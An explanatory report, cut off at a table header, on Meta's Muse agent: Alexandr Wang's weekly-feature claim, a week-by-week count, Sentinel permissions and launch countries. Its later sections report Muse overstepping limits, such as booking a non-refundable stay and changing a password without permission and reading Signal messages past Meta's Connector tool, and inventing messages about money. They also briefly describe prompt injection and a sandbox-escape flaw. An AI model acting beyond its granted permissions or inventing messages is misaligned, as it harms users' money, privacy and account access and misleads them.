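# Alexandr Wang on Muse's weekly updates and launches in new countries, and Meta's MTIA chip plans (November 2026)

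## What did Alexandr Wang say about Muse, and what is Muse?

Muse is a personal AI agent from Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through websites, apps and accounts as well as answering questions. People use Muse to shop, book travel, send email and handle everyday admin. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September 2026 and in the United Kingdom on 24 November. *Meta's AI agent Muse launches in the UK* (Clifton, 2026) described it as the first AI agent product from a Big Tech company there. In late November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, reportedly said that he and Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder and chief executive, were focused on Muse, on shipping new features every week and on launching in new countries. Meta's separate plans for its MTIA chips were in the news at the same time. MTIA is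 a family of in-house chips that, according to *Explaining MTIA* (Rijo, 2026), run the ranking and recommendation models behind Meta's ads and feeds.

Wang's November remark is a paraphrase, and its source, exact wording, day, place and the question that prompted it are all unconfirmed. Only its gist can be tested, and it would be unsafe to rely on any single word, even "every". AiSeek's *Meta brings Muse to the UK* (2026), a news summary that draws on The Guardian, does cite Wang, but on a different subject. He warned about how hard it would be to control a superintelligent AI a thousand times smarter than humans.

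The part about priorities is the easiest to believe. "The centerpiece of our vision for what we're building is Muse," Zuckerberg said at Connect, Meta's annual developer event, according to Newsroom America's *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026). On 21 October he said that Meta was entering a new phase with Muse and that the agent would in time bring in more revenue per user than the company's apps, as Bell (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. But Meta also presented new VR glasses and a wearable device at Connect, and it is unclear what, if anything, the company has given lower priority to make room for Muse.

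The weekly pace is much harder to measure, because "feature" has no fixed size. A new model, a link to one more shop, a choice of voices and a redesigned button could all qualify. In late September Wang was promoting new connections between Muse and four companies, Shopify, PayPal, Expedia and Instacart, according to 凤凰网's *Meta首席AI官连发300条推文，为Muse造势并嘲讽对手* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Business Insider. That could count as four features or as one. Software companies also often release a change first to a fraction of their users, one country or paying subscribers, so Meta could release something every week while many users went weeks without seeing anything new.

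Wang did not name the new countries or say when Muse would launch there. His remark is also undated, which affects how to read it. *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026) reported on 9 November that a British launch was close. If Wang spoke before 24 November, "new countries" may have meant little more than the United Kingdom. If he spoke after that, the phrase points to launches Meta had yet to carry out.

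### How Muse carries out a task

In October, Wang and Zuckerberg appeared together on a podcast hosted by John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. In that episode, *Muse Wonder* from Cheeky Pint (2026), Wang described his favourite use of Muse. His agent, called Oiler (users name their own), looks for increasingly obscure teas and buys some every week from a farm in Taiwan or Japan.

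Such a task starts in a chat window that resembles a text thread. Faisal (2026), in *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent in the UK*, explained that Muse turns the user's request into a plan and works through it across connected apps and websites. Muse does this work on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. Each user has a separate one in Meta's cloud, with a browser the user can watch, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. Reece (2026), in *Muse’s mission*, gives its size as 8 GB and cites the blogger John Gruber, who singled out this persistent Linux machine as the technically groundbreaking part of the product.

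The machine stays in the cloud, so the agent can keep working after its user closes the app. Zuckerberg explained how in a 25 September interview, which 龙 recounts in Chinese in *扎克伯格谈Muse*. Muse has a "heartbeat", meaning that the agent wakes at regular intervals, checks its user's goals and continues unfinished tasks. A user who wants a weekly search for tea therefore doesn't have to ask again each week.

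When the plan calls for an action on an outside service, such as ordering the tea, Muse proposes it to a separate system, Sentinel, which allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. Purchases and emails typically need approval. Once the user agrees, Muse places the order. Lower-risk actions that the user has already authorised go ahead without a new request. Meta's executives told Axios that they had tried to avoid asking too often, because people who have to approve every small step start doing it by reflex. Users can also let Muse read from a service without letting it change anything there, and can limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a period of time. Passwords are kept in a separate security module that the agent cannot read.

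Zuckerberg's favourite use, coaching in mixed martial arts, is stranger and shows what the virtual machine adds. Cameras in his gym record each round, and Muse pulls still images from the video and gives him notes during the break on his balance and hip position. Nobody at Meta built a feature for this; Muse writes the video-processing code itself, out of his sight. When the feedback took 30 seconds of a 60-second break, Zuckerberg told Muse to speed itself up. An agent that can write its own tools gains abilities that aren't listed in release notes, which is another reason a count of features only roughly measures how fast Muse changes.

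Both examples come from the people with the most reason to praise the product. 凤凰网 noted that Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, who tried Muse in September, found it useful but saw it fail at some tasks.

### The agent and the models that share its name

Meta uses the name Muse for several models and an agent. A model is a trained network that produces text, code or images in response to an input. The Muse agent is a product built around such a model, with the virtual machine, the browser, a memory and Sentinel added. The models came before the agent. Meta released Muse Spark, its first model since Wang's arrival, in April 2026 (Fortune, 2026). By July, Muse Spark was running the Meta AI assistant, an older chatbot separate from the agent, and outside developers could send requests to Muse Spark from their own software. Meta added Muse Image and Muse Video, which generate pictures and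 video clips, the same month (Fortune, 2026).

Version 1.3 of Muse Spark followed on 2 September, with better results in coding and in tasks that require a model to act. Wang said at the time that the improvements would help with future personal agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), and Meta released its personal agent six days later. On 12 October, Meta introduced two larger models, which *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) describes as the company's most capable to date.

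A new Muse model does not necessarily change the Muse agent. Six weeks after the release of Muse Wonder, Faisal and AiSeek both still named Muse Spark as the model behind the agent in Britain. Either Meta had kept the older model for that launch or the reports were out of date. In both cases, anyone checking Wang's claim about weekly features needs to separate announcements about the agent from announcements about models that developers pay to use or that generate images.

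### Wang, Scale AI and Meta Superintelligence Labs

Wang, 29, dropped out of MIT and co-founded Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models. In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models to a lukewarm reception, and Zuckerberg started asking people outside the company for advice. Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, tells the story as the two men told it on Cheeky Pint. Zuckerberg sent Wang a WhatsApp message during a staff meeting, they talked for about 44 minutes, and two days later Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. Wang put "talent density" first, writing that Meta needed a small number of very good people. He also called for a willingness to start from scratch.

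In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI and made Wang chief AI officer, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Zuckerberg had wanted to bring Wang over from Scale AI, and a hiring spree followed, with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Meta gathered its AI work into a new division under Wang, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). Staff felt "whiplashed" by the changes, according to Fortune.

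The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* names Wang as the leader of the effort, so he is about as well placed as anyone at Meta to know Muse's release schedule. He does not run all of Meta's AI work, though. In March 2026 the company set up a separate applied AI engineering group under Maher Saba, who reports to the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth. Fortune reported that many observers took the new group as a sign that Zuckerberg was hedging.

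Wang is also the product's loudest promoter. In about the first two weeks after the launch, Wang posted more than 300 times on X. Most of the posts were memes, nearly all were about Muse, and some mocked rival companies. A longer post in September was a kind of mission statement about people who want things fiercely and rarely get to say so. Reece, a software developer who writes about such products, found it "almost shockingly personal" compared with Meta's usual talk of connecting people. The November remark is partly promotion too, since a promise of something new every week gives current users a reason to stay and others a reason to try the app, whatever the engineering plan behind it.

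### Where Muse came from

The idea for Muse came from experimenting with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, which became popular at the start of 2026. Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub who works closely with Wang at MSL, was among the first people in the lab to use it. Friedman told the agent that he wanted to drink more water, and it began using his home cameras to check whether he did, and praised him when he had. In an interview with the podcaster David Senra, published in Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), Wang recalled that Friedman was somewhere between excited and afraid. Wang then spent several weeks of his spare time on OpenClaw too.

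In February 2026, Wang and Friedman both wrote internal memos. Friedman wrote two, titled "The Claw is the Law" and "Trust is a Must". Wang argued that a very capable agent might be, in a sense, the final form of consumer products. A prototype took one to two weeks to build, and they showed it to Meta's board, according to 字母榜's *汪滔交底：Muse是玩龙虾玩出来的* (2026), an account of the same interview. The prototype already included the mascot.

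Zuckerberg said in September that he, Friedman and Wang put together an early version at home from open-source tools, and realized that billions of people would want one if they didn't have to buy a computer for it and type commands into a terminal. The two accounts are broadly consistent. Zuckerberg said on Cheeky Pint that his martial arts coaching had started on OpenClaw, before Muse worked, and Wang remembered it as one of the first uses of the early prototypes.

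After building the prototype, the team spent seven months making it reliable. The models were unstable and the experience was poor, so the team listed more than a hundred abilities the agent should have, then tested and trained for them one by one. Wang says the team has fewer than 200 people, including both models and product. That cannot be the whole lab, because more than 200 researchers report directly to him, according to the summary 虎嗅网 published with the interview.

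A rough version of Muse took two weeks at most, and a version fit for the public took another seven months. If new features follow a similar pattern, each one will take much longer than a week to prepare. To release the promised weekly features, Meta would then need to work on many at once, ship small ones, or test less. Meta's standard for the launch itself is in dispute. 字母榜 noted that the New York Times had reported, a few days before the Senra interview came out, that Zuckerberg approved the release of Muse despite security concerns.

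### What the October interviews add

Wang's interview with Senra appeared on 11 October and the joint one on Cheeky Pint a day later, as Meta released Muse Wonder. Both were mostly about what Muse is and how Meta came to build it. In the Cheeky Pint chapter "Why the model is the product", Zuckerberg said Meta trains its models "end-to-end to be good personal agents" because a personal agent needs a different mix of skills from other AI products. It has to be good with images and video, for instance, which matter more to someone with a camera in the gym than to a programmer.

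Zuckerberg had made the same case in September with a better example. An agent that books a restaurant table may have information about its user's pregnancy or allergy. It should get the table while disclosing as little of this as possible, but a model trained mainly to write code has had little training in such discretion. Zuckerberg argued that many companies leave such skills out of their training, whereas Meta trains the whole model itself instead of building an agent on another company's model.

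The argument has some force, but it fits poorly with the weekly schedule. If the model is the product, the most important improvements come with new models, which are slow to make. Wang told Senra that training a frontier model takes several months, because a lab has to build the systems, prepare the data, train the model on a very large body of material and then train it further for particular behaviour. Meta's release dates support this, with gaps of several weeks to three months. Muse Spark appeared in April, an updated version was available by July, version 1.3 came at the start of September and Muse Wonder followed in mid-October.

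So most of what Meta can ship in any one week has to be in the software around the model. In September, Zuckerberg listed some of these features, including memory, task tracking, animated avatars and live voice conversation. Connections to shops and airlines are another example. Meta can also train an existing model further without announcing a new one. That might change the agent's behavior more than any listed feature, and users would have no easy way to tell it had happened.

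The ambition to enter new countries follows more directly from what the two men had already said. Zuckerberg predicted at Connect that billions of people would use Muse in the coming years. Ingham reported that the agent had passed 11 million users in the United States and Canada by early November. Those two countries have fewer than 400 million inhabitants combined, so Muse would need users elsewhere to reach even one billion.

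## Has Muse gained a new feature every week?

The public record doesn't show a new feature every week. Eleven weeks passed between the American launch on 8 September and the British launch on 24 November. In two of those weeks, Meta released a feature that people could start using: voice conversations on 5 November and phone calls on 12 November. In two others, it offered something that could loosely count as a feature, such as a new model or a link to a shop. One was the launch week, and the remaining six have no known dated change, though Meta may well have made unreported changes in those six weeks.

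Whether Muse gained a new feature every week depends on what counts as a feature. Under a strict rule, a feature must let the agent do something new, and ordinary users in at least one country must be able to use it that week. Previews and tests with selected users don't count. A loose rule also counts new models, announcements, hardware not yet on sale, and partner integrations (links between Muse and a particular company's service). The launch is the baseline, so neither rule counts features Muse already had then. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that already worked across people's everyday apps and learned from conversations. Users could also give it an avatar from the first day, according to Axios.

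The weeks below run from Tuesday to Monday because Meta launched Muse on a Tuesday. An item with an uncertain release date appears in the week it was first reported.

| Week | Dated changes to Muse | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–14 September | Launch in the United States | Baseline | Baseline |
| 15–21 September | None known | No | No |
| 22–28 September | Links to PayPal, Shopify, Expedia and Instacart; Connect announcements about the Mac, glasses, email and the Muse Charm device | No, unless the Mac app came out that week | Yes |
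| 29 September–5 October | None known | No | No |
| 6–12 October | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full (models) | No | Yes |
| 13–19 October | None known | No | No |
| 20–26 October | None known | No | No |
| 27 October–2 November | None known | No | No |
| 3–9 November | Voice conversations and expressive avatars | Yes | Yes |
| 10–16 November | Phone calls to US businesses, for paying users | Yes | Yes |
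| 17–23 November | None known | No | No |
| 24–30 November (after the eleven weeks) | Launch in the United Kingdom, with links to British companies | No | Yes |

That makes two qualifying weeks out of eleven under the strict rule and four under the loose one. The other weeks are weak evidence that Meta was idle, because it does not appear to publish release notes (dated lists of changes) for Muse, and the record therefore depends on newsroom posts and journalists. Journalists will report that an agent can make phone calls, but probably not that it has become slightly better at searching a calendar.

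Meta does much better if we count new items instead of weeks with something new. The eleven weeks contain four partner links, four Connect announcements, two models, voice, avatars and phone calls. That is 13 items, or slightly more than one a week on average, but eight of them fall in the week of Connect. Meta could defend "something new every week" as an average, but a user who opened the app once a week would usually have found no newly announced feature.

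November fits Wang's remark best. Voice and phone calls came out on consecutive Thursdays, after more than eight weeks in which no dated change clearly meets the strict rule. If he was describing a pace the team had just reached or was aiming for, the October gap matters less.

### What the entries amount to

Dina (2026) reported in *Meta’s AI chief wants Muse to make you $1,000* that PayPal and Shopify were opening their checkouts to Muse by 22 September. Muse could already buy things through its browser, finding the right buttons on a shop's website and filling in the forms as a person would. A direct link usually lets an agent send the order straight to the seller's system, so less can go wrong when a shop redesigns its pages. Because this makes an existing ability more dependable, it is an integration under the rules above. The Shopify link can still reach a great many separate shops,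 since Shopify provides their checkout. The dates when the Expedia and Instacart links began working are uncertain.

Connect took place on 23 and 24 September, according to Meta's *News for Developers*, and Meta announced more there than it released. 华尔街见闻's *Meta AI主管Alexandr Wang：为何我要做Muse* (2026) describes the Muse Charm as a separate pocket-sized device for talking to the agent. It gives prices for Meta's new VR glasses ($1,299) and the third generation of its Ray-Ban glasses (from $249), but none for the Charm. According to a 24 September headline from the same outlet, Muse was coming to glasses, the Mac and email. The Mac app existed by 5 November, when Meta named it as one of the places where voice would work. If Meta released the app during Connect, there is a case for counting a third week under the strict rule.

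Meta's AI glasses show why announcements need a separate category. Meta said at the September launch that Muse would come to the glasses soon, and the glasses featured again at Connect. Faisal reported that at the British launch two months later, Meta was still promising Muse on the glasses in the coming months. Under the loose rule, the same feature could count three times before anyone in Britain had used it.

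Model releases are hard to count for a different reason. Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, six days before the table begins. The company made it available that day in Muse Code, its coding product, and to outside developers, at the same price as the previous version. Axios reported that a "max reasoning" version would follow after more safety testing, so this release was split into two parts.

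The two Muse Wonder models of 12 October are harder to classify. Meta promoted them for personal and professional tasks that require a model to act, and the notes to the Cheeky Pint episode mention active memory, coding and multimodal perception. Gangwar (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI agent gets a voice chat mode*, listed them among the upgrades the agent had received since launch. If Gangwar is right, the October models may have been the biggest change of the autumn. That is hard to reconcile with the British reports naming Muse Spark, unless Meta gives the larger models only to some users. The table includes them under the loose rule, which may be too generous.

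Voice is a much clearer case. Meta previewed live conversations at Connect. A few days later Shabanov (2026), in *Meta prepares screen viewing and web voice calls for Muse*, found that the company was preparing voice calls in the browser, with no date for a wider release. The article also described a feature that would let Muse keep watching the user's screen. That feature is not in the table because it has no known release. Voice arrived on 5 November, 43 days after Connect opened. Users tap a phone icon in the app, choose from hundreds of voices and talk while the avatar's expressions follow the conversation. The avatar improves something people already had, so voice and avatars together count once under the strict rule, which counts by week anyway.

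Meta added phone calls to Muse on 12 November. Bell (2026), in *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf*, reported that Muse can schedule appointments, make reservations and wait on hold. Keverenge (2026), in *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*, traced the feature to a limited test in September and compared it with one that Google already offered on its Pixel phones. Meta restricted calls to paying subscribers in the United States. Free users there gained one of the two strict features, and users in Canada gained neither.

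The British launch came the day after the eleven weeks ended. *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK* (Levytam, 2026) reports that it brought links to local retailers and travel services. These links add another week under the loose rule but not under the strict one, because they gave the agent access to new companies rather than a new kind of ability.

### How Meta could release something every week

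Muse runs in Meta's cloud, so the company can change the agent without asking anyone to download an update. Changes to the app itself take longer because Apple and Google review new versions before offering them in their stores. Live voice, for example, needed a new icon and microphone access. A better method of comparing insurance quotes would need nothing new on the phone, and the user might notice only that the next comparison was more thorough.

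Meta can also give a change to some users before the rest, which engineers call a staged release. Engineers typically put the new code on the servers behind a switch and turn it on for perhaps 1 percent of users. They watch for errors and complaints, then raise the share in steps or turn the switch off. This finds faults that a company's own tests miss. Suppose a fault spoils one task in 10,000. If 200 employees try one task each, there is about a 2 percent chance that any of them will see it. If 1 percent of Muse's 11 million users, or 110,000 people, run one task each, the fault should turn up about 11 times.

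Staged release also makes it hard to date a feature. The phone call feature reached a few people in September and American subscribers in November, and it may reach free users later or never. Meta could truthfully call it new at each stage. A change that reaches 1 percent of users and then disappears is also a new feature for them that week, though nobody else would know of it.

If every weekly feature were as large as the two strict ones, voice and calls, Meta would have to develop several at once. Voice took at least six weeks from preview to release, and calls took at least seven from the first reports of testing. By Little's law, a standard result in queueing theory, the average number of items in progress equals the rate at which they finish multiplied by the time each one takes. At one feature a week, Meta would need six or seven under way at a time. The true number would be higher,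 because the team must have started on both voice and calls before the public heard of them. With six or seven features under way, a team of fewer than 200 would have roughly 30 people for each, if they do nothing else. That is possible, but smaller features would make a weekly pace far easier.

Research on the models is even harder to schedule. In the interview that 虎嗅网 published, Wang compared this kind of work to digging for diamonds, as opposed to building a skyscraper, meaning that a few finds account for most of the value. Nobody can plan to make such a find every week, the way a construction firm can plan to finish a floor.

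A better model can make Muse more useful without changing the app's menus or buttons. The model determines how Muse interprets a request, which website it opens and what it does when a page fails to load, so one update can affect nearly every task. Small gains in accuracy matter because errors add up over a long task. If a booking takes ten steps and Muse gets each step right 95 percent of the time, it completes the booking about 60 percent of the time, assuming errors are independent. At 99 percent per step, it completes about 90 percent of bookings.

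The strict rule may therefore be too hard on Meta. If the team has kept training for abilities one by one, as it did before the launch, and makes one of them noticeably more reliable each week, Wang's claim is fair, even though no table of announcements could confirm it. An update that improves Muse at most tasks may also make it worse at a few.

### What the features did in practice

Independent tests are scarce, and most of them concern abilities that Muse had from the start. Android Authority, the technology site for which Gangwar writes, tried the agent a week after the launch and was impressed. Katie Notopoulos's September test for Business Insider was more mixed. 华尔街见闻 was harsher in a 25 September headline that described degraded service and failing agents, which it attributed to a shortage of computing power at a time when Muse had fewer than a million daily users. Some of the work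 in the weeks that followed may have gone into keeping existing features running.

A few days after the launch, Wang started a campaign on X by asking whether Muse could make its users $1,000. Joseph Devoy, a startup founder, replied that Muse had found car insurance $3,500 a year cheaper than his own. The agent reportedly bought the new policy and cancelled the old one in about five minutes. Nick Prince, a product manager at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said Muse saved him $1,250 at a car dealership by steering him away from extras and a large fee. Others described smaller finds, including an unused $200 gift card and a refund for a book subscription that someone had forgotten to cancel.

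These stories describe plausible uses of an agent that can read email and fill in forms, but they are poor evidence of how well it usually works. According to Dina's summary of Business Insider's reporting, many of the replies came from Meta employees. None included independent before-and-after figures. People who saved nothing had little reason to post, and a cheaper insurance policy may simply cover less. The stories also date from the first two weeks, so they are better evidence about the launch version than about anything Meta added later.

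Nearly all the available detail about Muse's voice feature comes from Meta. In its announcement, reproduced in WebWire's *Give Your Muse a Voice*, the company suggests using voice to brainstorm, plan a trip or rehearse for an interview, and says Muse will work on tasks in the background while the user talks. Gangwar's article and Blake (2026), in *Meta’s Muse Gets Real-Time Voice and Expressive Avatars, Not in Canada Yet*, report the announcement without testing its claims. It is still unclear how well Muse handles interruptions, background noise or a change of mind halfway through a request.

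During the September test, people in a call centre made some of the phone calls that users had asked Muse to make, according to *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026). One internal comment predicted coverage along the lines of "their AI is not good enough so they still need humans". *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* (Stanciuc, 2026) added that the callers were contractors and that some staff had raised privacy concerns.

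Using people in a test can show a company what users want from a feature before the software is ready, and it can supply examples of successful calls, so it isn't necessarily a sign of failure. But it makes the test a poor guide to what the AI could do by itself in September. It is also unclear from the reports how Meta divided the work between people and software once it released the feature in November.

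Many businesses hang up on AI callers, according to a TechCrunch report that Owen (2026) summarises in *What Muse's paid-only AI phone calls mean for you*. Meta cannot solve this problem in the released version with better software alone. A user may save half an hour on hold with a cable company but fail to book a restaurant table because the staff hang up. The cost is also hard to judge. The $20 monthly plan includes 500 million tokens a week (tokens are the small units of text by which AI companies measure use) and the $100 plan includes 3 billion, but TechCrunch did not explain how calls count towards those limits. Owen recommends trying a few low-stakes calls before paying for the larger plan.

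## What can go wrong when an agent with access to accounts changes every week?

A faulty update to an agent can make it send a message, spend money or expose private data before its user notices, whereas a faulty chatbot update mostly produces bad answers, which do little harm until somebody acts on them. Meta employees and at least one outside user have reported that Muse made mistakes of all these kinds. The public reports are evidence that Muse makes harmful errors, but not that frequent changes cause them, because none of the reports traces a mistake to a particular update.

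### Why updates to an agent are risky

Training a model to book flights more reliably can also change how it writes email. The training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and the model uses the same weights for every task. In an ordinary app, a programmer can usually rewrite the payment page without affecting the calendar.

Wang's team gave different versions of the model to different users. He told Senra that the experience was extremely sensitive to the model's quality, according to 虎嗅网. Among other things, the versions differed in whether Muse came back to its user when it needed guidance. A new model may therefore change how often Muse checks with people, as well as how well it does the work.

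Engineers call it a regression when an update breaks something that used to work. If an update has an independent 1 percent chance of damaging each of an agent's 100 abilities, the chance that it damages at least one is about 63 percent. The real figure for Muse isn't public, but an update has more chances to break something when an agent does many things.

A staged release limits how many people a fault can reach, but it reveals the fault only when some of them run into it. The 11 spoiled tasks in the earlier example would be 11 poor answers if they came from a chatbot, but with Muse they could be 11 emails to the wrong person, which Meta can't take back by switching off the new code.

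New connections bring a different risk, called prompt injection. Each new service that Muse can use gives it more text written by strangers to read, such as emails and shop pages, and an attacker can hide instructions in that text. In its security guidance for developers, Meta lists leaks of private data and forced actions on a user's behalf among the possible results.

### How Muse's permissions work

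According to 林's (2026) summary of Meta's security document in *Alexandr Wang談Muse，AI代辦寄信、購物前誰確認*, users can limit a permission by task or time, grant it for a single session, or grant it until they withdraw it.

Suppose Muse wants to send an email it has drafted to the user's landlord. Meta (2026) explains in its launch post that Sentinel runs on the same virtual machine as Muse, separated from it at the system level, and must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorises what is about to leave the machine. If the user has given Muse lasting permission to send email, the message may go out at once. If the action needs the user's approval, the task pauses and a separate screen shows what Muse wants to do. The user can later tap Muse's avatar to see a full record of its activity and its current permissions.

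By default, Muse can browse ordinary websites without asking, while actions that are hard to reverse need confirmation. Users can change these defaults.

The weak point is reflexive approval, which Meta's executives said they wanted to avoid. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved roughly 93 percent of permission requests and paid less attention to each request the more they saw. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have been reasonable. But someone who has good reason to approve 13 of every 14 requests will have trouble noticing the one they should refuse.

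林 describes a test of Muse in which approval did work for Lance Ulanoff, a TechRadar journalist. Ulanoff connected his Gmail account and asked whether he had missed anything urgent. Muse found a message from a public relations contact and drafted a reply offering a meeting or a call. He didn't want either at that stage, so he had Muse remove the offer, accept the confidentiality terms and ask for pictures and product details before telling it to send the email.

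Sentinel would have had trouble catching that mistake. It can confirm that an email is about to go out and that the user allows Muse to send email, but the problem was that Ulanoff didn't want the meeting. If he had given Muse lasting permission to send replies, the offer might have gone out before he read it.

### Does an old permission cover a new action?

Suppose a user connects an online calendar in September and gives Muse lasting permission to add and move events. In November, an update lets Muse invite other people to those events. An invitation changes the calendar, which the user has allowed, but it also sends a message to somebody else. The user never considered this when giving permission, because Muse couldn't send invitations in September.

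What happens next depends on how Meta defines the permission. If the permission covers the whole calendar service, Muse can send the invitation without asking the user. The same is probably true if it covers "write" access, since inviting someone writes to the calendar. If it covers only the actions that existed when the user agreed, Sentinel should find no matching policy and ask.

The published rules don't settle this. Neither Meta's launch post nor 林's summary of the security document mentions actions added later. Two details suggest that Muse would ask again. Sentinel considers the particular action as well as the service, and Meta says Muse checks with people before sensitive actions such as sending an email. But low-risk actions can go ahead without a request, and it is unclear whether Meta would treat a calendar invitation as low-risk.

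Meta could require fresh approval for every new action. That would best protect my imaginary calendar user from surprises, but with new features every week it would also mean more requests, and more requests make people less careful.

The closest real case comes from *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters investigation. It describes a Meta employee whose Muse reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She said she had never given Muse access to other apps. Reuters then reproduced the access with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. On an Android phone, Muse read the messages through its permission to see notifications. On a Mac, it used screenshots and Apple's tools for people with disabilities. In both cases it bypassed Connector, Meta's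 own tool for linking apps. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

Nobody has shown that an update caused this, but it resembles the calendar example because Muse used a broad permission from its initial setup in a way the user did not expect. Ma (2026) reported in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* that a colleague of the employee found notification access on by default on Android, whereas a Meta spokesperson said that people must opt in and that Mac users must confirm their choice twice. Even if Meta is right, someone who lets an app see notifications may not realise that an agent will read private messages and bring them up later.

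The spokesperson also said that employees test versions of Muse that differ from the public one. That may explain some of the staff complaints, but it explains the Signal case less well, because Reuters reproduced that case with people outside Meta.

### What has gone wrong so far

Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions by Muse. One employee said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission (Constantin, 2026, *An extreme privacy violation*). Another was chatting with Muse about tides and fishing weather when it added the balances of two bank accounts. He had never discussed banking with it and feared the figures belonged to someone else.

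A member of Wang's division gave colleagues a different explanation in early November. Built-in prompts push Muse to start conversations between sessions, and it appeared to be inventing messages in response, often about money or security. Reuters could not establish whether the information was invented or came from other users. If the explanation is right, a feature meant to keep people engaged produced some of the most alarming messages, and this required no change to Muse's permissions.

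These posts are a poor guide to how often Muse fails, because many came from a group for reporting problems and the number of successful tasks is unknown. Meta called the examples "isolated incidents".

Matt Robb, who is outside the company, used Muse to sell something on Facebook Marketplace, and it agreed a price, gave the buyer his address and arranged a pickup. Robb said he found out only after the buyer had come to his building and waited. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, pointed out that Robb's screenshots don't establish whether he had authorised this. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs said he was investigating, and that in earlier reports of this kind Meta had consistently found that Muse followed instructions and asked for permission correctly. But an agent can ask correctly and still leave users unsure what they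 have agreed to, which matters because Meta's terms hold them responsible for what it does.

Meta knew about some problems before the launch. 凤凰网's *Meta发布AI智能体Muse* (2026) recounts a 9 October New York Times report on an August meeting at which Zuckerberg, Wang and Friedman discussed Instinct, a 14-person startup whose own agent was quickly becoming popular. Three people familiar with the meeting said Zuckerberg decided that Muse could launch despite the risks. Two of them said Wang and Friedman knew about safety problems in recent tests. In one test, Muse had changed a user's password without permission, which could lock people out of their own accounts.

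A Meta spokesperson denied that Instinct had changed the company's plans and said the earlier delays had helped to get everything right, as Jornal 24 Horas' *Zuckerberg ignorou riscos de segurança para acelerar lançamento do Muse, diz jornal* (2026) reported. There is good evidence that the delays happened. Muse was largely finished by May, according to 字母榜, and Zuckerberg insisted on holding it back to improve its safety. Vu Tran, a member of the team, later recalled arguing for an earlier release. But the spokesperson's reply concerns Zuckerberg's motive and does not address how serious the remaining risks were when he approved the launch.

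Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reported that security teams were still working nights and weekends in the final two weeks before launch to fix flaws in the system that isolates users' machines. The article quoted a Meta source who called the protections "half-baked". Meta said it was proud of its work to make Muse safe.

### The case for frequent updates

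Frequent updates also deliver fixes sooner. Meta said on 18 November that it had already dealt with many of the invented messages, at most about two weeks after the internal explanation. Meta's statement is the only evidence for this. With quarterly updates, users might have waited until the new year for these fixes. A slower schedule would also leave newly discovered security flaws open for longer.

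Muse would also become less reliable if Meta stopped updating it, because websites change their pages, and Apple changed its operating system in November to give people more control over the data agents use. Small updates also make problems easier to trace than large ones do. If complaints rise after Meta changes one thing, its engineers know where to look first.

Meta's testing before the launch was more demanding than the New York Times story might suggest. The team tested more than 100 abilities, each with its own test and minimum standard for release. Wang told Senra that many versions of the model met about 80 of the standards and failed about 20, and that the team kept training until a special version of Muse Spark 1.3 met them all. Repeating all the tests before each update should catch many regressions. However, Wang described them as tests for the launch, and it is unclear whether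 Meta also uses them for weekly changes.

Muse still had problems after it passed the list. Testing whether it can book a room may be little help in predicting whether it will book one that nobody asked for. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told Reuters on launch day that the extra work had let Muse "hit the minimum bar", and that nobody could promise it would never make a mistake.

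Meta's wider record is a reason to be cautious about speed. In the same launch-day report, Paul wrote that major technical and security incidents across the company had risen 40 percent in a year, because of a surge in AI-written code and problems with agents. The time staff spent dealing with them had risen 70 percent. These figures cover far more than Muse, but they suggest that Meta was already struggling to check its software as fast as it produced it.

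The risk of a weekly schedule therefore depends heavily on what Meta releases. A fix for invented messages is worth shipping quickly, but a new way to spend money or contact strangers can wait for more testing, even if Meta then has nothing to announce that week. Users can reduce their own risk by choosing permissions that end with the task, since these will usually expire before the next update.

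## Where is Muse available, and what does a launch in a new country take?

By 7 December 2026, Meta had launched Muse in the United States, Canada, Japan, Singapore, Mexico, Australia, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The British launch is the best documented. Meta held talks with regulators for weeks beforehand, changed its terms and arranged links to well-known shops and travel companies. Much less is known about how it prepared for the EU launch, and the list of fully supported EU countries is uncertain.

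### Launches so far

Meta launched Muse in the United States and Canada on 8 September, according to Koh (2026) in *Meta rolls out consumer AI agent in Singapore*. More than six weeks later, on 23 October, Meta released it in Japan, its first market outside North America according to Japan Today's *Meta launches personal AI agent Muse in Japan*. The Singapore launch came five days after that.

The launches in Mexico and Australia are harder to date. Koh did not mention Mexico when listing the earlier launches on 28 October, but Ingham listed it among the new markets on 9 November, so Meta probably released Muse there between those dates. Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) added Australia on 26 November.

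| Place | Launch | Local companies named |
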